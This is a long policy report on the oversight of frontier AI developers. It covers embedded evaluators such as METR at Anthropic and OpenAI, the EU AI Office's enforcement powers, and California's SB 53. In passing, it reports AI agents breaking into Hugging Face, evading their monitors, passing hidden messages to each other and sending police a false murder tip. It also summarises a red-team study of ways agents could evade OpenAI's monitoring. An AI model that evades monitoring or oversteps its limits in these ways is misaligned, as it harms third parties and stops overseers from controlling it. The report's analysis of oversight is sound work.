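| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
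| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government |

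Developers frequently retrain their models and change their agents' permissions, so a review in March is poor evidence about the same systems in July. This is the main reason to prefer a permanent team to occasional visits. A permanent team also has less need for surprise inspections, because the company can't put things in order just for a visit.

Developers worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal. Courts can demand an outside expert's records, and one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding evaluators remains voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them, which is an argument for making embedding compulsory.

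To ease such worries, Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This is a bad idea. Some New York employers paid for bias audits of their hiring software and then declined to publish the results, and an exit clause would let an AI company do the same. Such a clause is also hard to reconcile with Charnock and colleagues' own recommendation that evaluators should control what they publish.

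### What bank and nuclear inspectors can do

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. A US nuclear plant must give the government's resident inspectors the same access that regular employees have, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

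Government regulators have more power than independent evaluators when a company refuses to cooperate. US examiners can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. The nuclear regulator can shut down a plant. If Anthropic refuses to show METR a document, METR can say so publicly or stop work.

Banks and nuclear operators also pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so they can't withhold payment when they dislike a finding. METR takes no fees from developers but depends on them for access, which they can withdraw. Banking also has stricter rules on changing jobs. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

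METR publishes its conclusions, which gives AI evaluators one advantage over bank examiners. Reports on individual banks are confidential, so a bank's customers rarely learn what the examiners found.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may be a closer match than either. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country approves each inspector, can send its own officials with them, and gives them access to agreed points in the facilities it has declared. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. The expulsions were at least a public warning, and it would be a similar warning if an AI company expelled its evaluators. But the IAEA works under treaties and can report a country to the UN Security Council, while AI evaluators have only a contract.

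### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October, two weeks after signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and a place to work. They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

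OpenAI announced its agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Six employees of METR | SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
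| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | More limited rights than METR's | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

On paper, METR has the best terms at Anthropic. OpenAI has more independent evaluators, so one is more likely to notice what another missed, but their agreed scope can exclude the area where a problem occurs. In July, the problem at OpenAI occurred in test runs that its monitors didn't cover.

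No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Either could end even a permanent arrangement whenever it wanted, though doing so now would attract attention.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk claim

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times before this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. According to the report, the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without Anthropic noticing. If a model was misaligned only in some situations, the report argues, the expected harm was low, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst of it.

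In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with most of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

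The reason for this verdict matters more than the verdict itself, because good safeguards might still work on next year's model, while an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with every model Anthropic trains.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR had its new access. Even so, examples missing from the public version changed their view of one safeguard by suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

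### Measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve

A separate METR assessment was much more thorough. If AI speeds up AI research, each model helps build the next one sooner, and overseers have less time to test it. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for this acceleration.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because such a small survey provided little information about the overall risk.

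This time, about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but still gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

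Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

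The interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a period of fairly slow progress before late 2025, which makes almost any later period look fast.

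The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Without them, the scores could be showing a single jump.

METR's explanation of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026 is subjective. If the pace has doubled, that estimate means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

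Some of the interviews supported this. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster programming doesn't shorten a training run, so a researcher can be far more productive while the company's models improve only somewhat faster.

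### What readers could not see in the public report

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested a speed-up much further below two than Anthropic had estimated.

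METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's finding may have prompted this statement, though Anthropic gave its own reasons.

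METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe the important evidence it had left out, but not always clearly, because a clear description could reveal the confidential information.

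Earlier redactions had been far less serious. When METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, there were five redactions, and METR (2026) judged that none of the missing passages would have added much to the public's understanding of the risk. The amount of redaction grew because METR was now looking at more sensitive material. Deeper access made the conclusion better informed but the report harder for outsiders to check.

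Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions had this effect but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, especially to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but a weaker one for letting the company under review decide what to remove. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

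A second evaluator could reduce that reliance by reading the same evidence and reporting whether it agreed. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat the most important parts of METR's analysis.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR has also worked inside OpenAI. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in.

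The investigators had much less access than METR had at Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would have acted differently with other instructions. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many transcripts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigation like this can describe what the agents under investigation wrote and did, but it can't easily establish why they did it or confirm that nothing is missing.

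Working on site did help with the second problem. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

In a longer project, an employee from each group spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on 21 July. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have evaded the monitors. The testers also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs when the project began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

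Both this project and the March pilot at Anthropic found faults that the developer could fix. This is good evidence that embedded evaluators find problems that staff overlook, but there is less evidence that they prevent incidents. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, four months after the pilot, which had examined only part of the company's monitoring.

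### Whether the evaluators are independent

The harshest criticism came in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and too small, and has no authority over it.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to refuse the audit.

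METR's funding is harder to trace. It accepts no cash from AI companies but takes free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens worth millions of dollars are still a benefit. METR has also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant its grant to RAND for METR but admits to having no proof.

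According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive the loss of Anthropic's tokens. That funding doesn't resolve the complaint about donors, because an evaluator can take no payments from a company and still rely on people who profit when the company does well.

Gyges is right about size. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks. That was enough for one well-defined question, but a team of six can't follow everything that thousands of people and their agents do.

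Gyges also expected METR's staff to know that Anthropic could remove them if they didn't "play nice". This doesn't seem to have kept METR quiet. In its autumn publications, it called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. But METR also agreed in both reviews that the current risk was low. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to train or use, which is when the pressure on it would be greatest.

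In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require evaluators inside the leading developers, along with other controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gyges had already argued that the phrase didn't fit the arrangement with METR, because METR had never been a regulator. The charge has some force against rules that let companies choose their own evaluators, but less against a law that gives someone else the choice.

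### Minimum conditions

Many supporters of embedding share part of the concern. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out what would make the practice credible:

- Evaluators are independent. No AI developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the developer, and no payment depends on what they find.
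- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they can disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Redaction is limited in time and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers can't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators keep their funding after publishing them.
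- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The signatories include scientists with no obvious stake in the outcome, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and also people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all do this kind of work.

METR's position at Anthropic meets most of these conditions on paper. Accenture's looks doubtful because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, which is hard not to count as significant other business. Among OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire raises a concern because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in it in 2025 and may still hold a stake. Neither connection shows that an assessment is biased, but readers should know about both.

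The redactions in the November assessment are a borderline case. The letter allows developers to protect intellectual property, which includes methods for speeding up research, but that exception was presumably not meant to cover most of the important evidence in a report.

### Informing and compelling

METR does not claim the powers that Gyges says it lacks. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It can, however, tell the public, investors and legislators things that only the developer knew. In September, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident.

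Information can be enough to get a fault fixed when the company is embarrassed by it or didn't know about it. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring without a regulator ordering it to. Information is less likely to be enough when the fix is expensive, such as delaying a model that competitors are about to match.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be required to answer each finding, that the company publish which recommendations it accepted, and that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the board. These steps would make it harder for the company to ignore a report, but the board could still decide to do nothing, so the researchers also want evaluators to be able to go to a government body as a last resort.

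In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could read the redacted evidence without publishing it and question Anthropic's researchers under oath, whether or not the company consented.

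## The EU AI Office and providers of general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents without a subpoena from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as Anthropic. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies that refuse. It exercises these powers through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024.

By early December, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their agents' break-ins but had not opened a formal investigation of either company.

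### From a request to a fine

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | To check whether a developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or other means, including source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU |
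| 93 | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | If the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The 3% limit matters most for large developers, since it exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The fines of up to 7% mentioned in some news reports apply to other breaches, such as using AI in ways the Act bans.

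Accounts differ on what happens if a company ignores a request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request, followed by a fine only if the company ignores that too. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company for the refusal alone. A company can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. This threat is probably more useful, because a company is more likely to leave something out, as Cruise did in its crash reports, than to refuse to answer.

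The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Before it requires a developer to act under Article 93, it can also hold talks and accept binding commitments instead. California barred Waymo from freeways within two days of an incident, but the four articles contain no comparable emergency procedure, so it is unclear how quickly the Commission could take a dangerous model off the market.

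Even so, compulsory access is a real change. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, but Stan reports that Anthropic agreed to share Mythos only in June, after months of talks. Since August, the Commission has had the legal power to require access.

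### What developers owe

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own obligations. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

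The Act places stricter duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers their developers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

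Most of these duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains in detail how to assess a systemic risk, which the Act does not. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

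Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and how to measure that risk. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer therefore writes both the argument that the Commission sees and much of the standard for judging it.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to assess the model, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter because there are few such groups, and even METR is small. Pre-release testing would also have missed some of the worst problems of 2026, such as OpenAI's unmonitored training runs.

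For incidents, the Code sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its model to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so under the five-day rule it had until 25 July. The warnings since late May didn't start the five-day period. A company with poor monitoring can therefore take longer to report an incident without missing the deadline, although the poor monitoring may itself break the Act.

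### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

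The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). It did not name them. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), they are in the US, Europe and Asia.

They may not all have received the same questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to only some developers, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Euractiv treats the copyright requests as a separate batch, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission's total probably covers both batches, which would mean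 far fewer than 30 companies had to explain their safety practices.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These questions are sensible, but the last one concerns customers. A company could answer it accurately without mentioning that it left its own tests unmonitored, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

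### Questions about the break-ins

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This may have been a new round of questions or a fuller account of the October round, which is the only one that *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI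 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions.

The Commission can test a company better by asking how many incidents it has had than by asking about its policies, because it can compare the number with what victims, whistleblowers and outside evaluators report. If a break-in that the company didn't report comes to light later, the company will have to explain why it left it out.

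Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a closed test and attacks real systems (MLex, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

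The Commission has two good replies. First, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, points out that one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties for that model whatever the status of the other one. Second, some duties begin before release, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in the most advanced class. It would be strange to require that notice but let the developer ignore the model's risks until release.

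Neither reply fully settles the matter. If the next break-in involves only an unreleased model in a test that its developer believed was closed, the Commission would have to persuade a court that an escape turns a closed test into a real-world one, or that the duty to assess risks covers internal research. Some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models in testing. Amending it would be more reliable than waiting for a court to decide.

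The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

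### Staff, money and outside help

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, attributes these figures to a reply Virkkunen gave the European Parliament before August. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that will use the new powers has 36 people. The difference is small, and Virkkunen's official figure is safer to use. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the office is also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but does not say how many will test models.

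The AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had well over 100 responsibilities but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The office had nonetheless hired some well-regarded specialists, including people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

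The office belongs to the Commission's digital department, so it can't set its own budget or salaries. It hires on EU pay scales, which are far below what frontier developers offer senior researchers. This makes it hard to recruit the people who best understand how these companies train and monitor their models.

Contractors can fill some of the gap. The European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety in a tender worth about €9 million, which includes one contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. Contractors can build and run tests, but the office still needs staff who can judge whether the tests are good. The office also has to check whether a contractor works for the developers it would be testing.

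A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and national authorities. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model that poses a specific risk across the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. But panel members have other jobs and can't monitor developers every day.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about 28 person-weeks. A safety unit of 40 people could complete about 15 similar assessments a year if it spent a quarter of its time on them. That would be enough to examine each leading developer more than once, but not to follow every model and every change to a company's monitoring. This estimate assumes that the unit's staff are as experienced as METR's and that companies provide what the unit requests.

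### Complaints and whistleblowers

People other than the developer can report problems to the office through three channels. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report a suspected breach by a company the office supervises. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. People who work with a developer can use a whistleblower tool, and the office promises to keep what they send confidential.

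The whistleblower tool is the most valuable of the three for the kind of failure that happened in 2026. An internal team at OpenAI knew that the company's agents were leaving each other messages in May, which a customer couldn't have known. But employees in California may hesitate to use the tool because EU law gives them less protection from retaliation than staff in Europe.

### The UK institute

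The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit but much less legal power. The British government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It tests frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

No law requires a developer to give the institute a model or answer its questions, and the institute can't fine anyone. It has depended on developers' goodwill while gaining years of experience in testing models. The AI Office can insist on access but has yet to show publicly what it can do with it. The two bodies could help each other, and the office has already recruited one of its specialists from the institute.

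### National authorities

The AI Office supervises an AI system only if the same company made the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems, including most of the hiring and credit tools that will have to meet the Article 14 rules on human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

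The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point was 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites the European Parliament's research service. More may have done so since.

Naming a contact point is only a first step, because a ministry can be named without hiring anyone. The Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and funding, and those reports would be a better measure of readiness. The Commission has warned that enforcement depends on countries giving these authorities adequate resources.

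### Learning of an incident from the company

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

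If the officials are right, Benifei was wrong about the order of events. But OpenAI disclosed its role publicly a day after linking its agents to the break-in, so the Commission knew of that role at most about a day before the public did. On either account, the AI Office learned what had happened from the company responsible.

Like the AI Office, the FDA and NHTSA depend heavily on reports from the companies they regulate, so this reliance is not unusual. In July, the Commission could not yet compel answers. Since then it has been enforcing actively, though more slowly than critics want. It has questioned more than 30 companies and, if Euronews is right, has refused to settle for what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.

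The stronger criticism concerns verification. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two members of the European Parliament and several groups that campaign for stricter AI rules. A formal request doesn't solve this problem, because the reply is another declaration. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if the Commission can tell when an answer is misleading.

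### What would count as verification

The AI Office could start by repeating a test, such as OpenAI's experiment on how well its customer safeguards keep models from attacking outside systems. Under Article 92, the office could ask for access to the same models, run them with and without those safeguards, and publish how closely its results matched OpenAI's. Even matching results would show that the office can run such tests.

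A claim that there were no other incidents is harder to check. Suppose Anthropic's search of 9.2 million transcripts had missed 100 that revealed further incidents. If the AI Office read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random, it would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. The office would need to run its own search software on the full set and confirm that the set was complete. Anthropic's first search used an incomplete set.

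The office could also test the company's search by planting transcripts of invented break-ins, much as the EDPS suggests testing human overseers with artificial anomalies. If the office planted 30 cases and the search found them all, the office could be 95% confident that the search catches at least 90% of similar cases. It would learn less about incidents that nobody had thought to imitate, such as the false tip in Philadelphia.

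The most convincing evidence would be a serious fault that the office found before the developer disclosed it. New York's State Comptroller provided such evidence when it found violations that the city's agency had missed, as did METR when it found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, its findings should show which facts came from the companies' replies and which its own staff established.

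## Disclosure laws and outside auditors for frontier AI in the United States

The US has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, and no federal agency has the AI Office's power to demand a frontier developer's safety records. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

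### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has most of the duties:

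- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

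Under SB 53, the company writes its own framework and must then follow it. It can weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must describe how it approaches outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

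Only the state's Attorney General can sue under these rules, and only large developers can be sued. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to about $300 million.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

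SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer in another role who notices agents behaving alarmingly may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

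### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definitions make this unsurprising. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
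- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category arguably applied, and it requires deceiving the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but many wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing.

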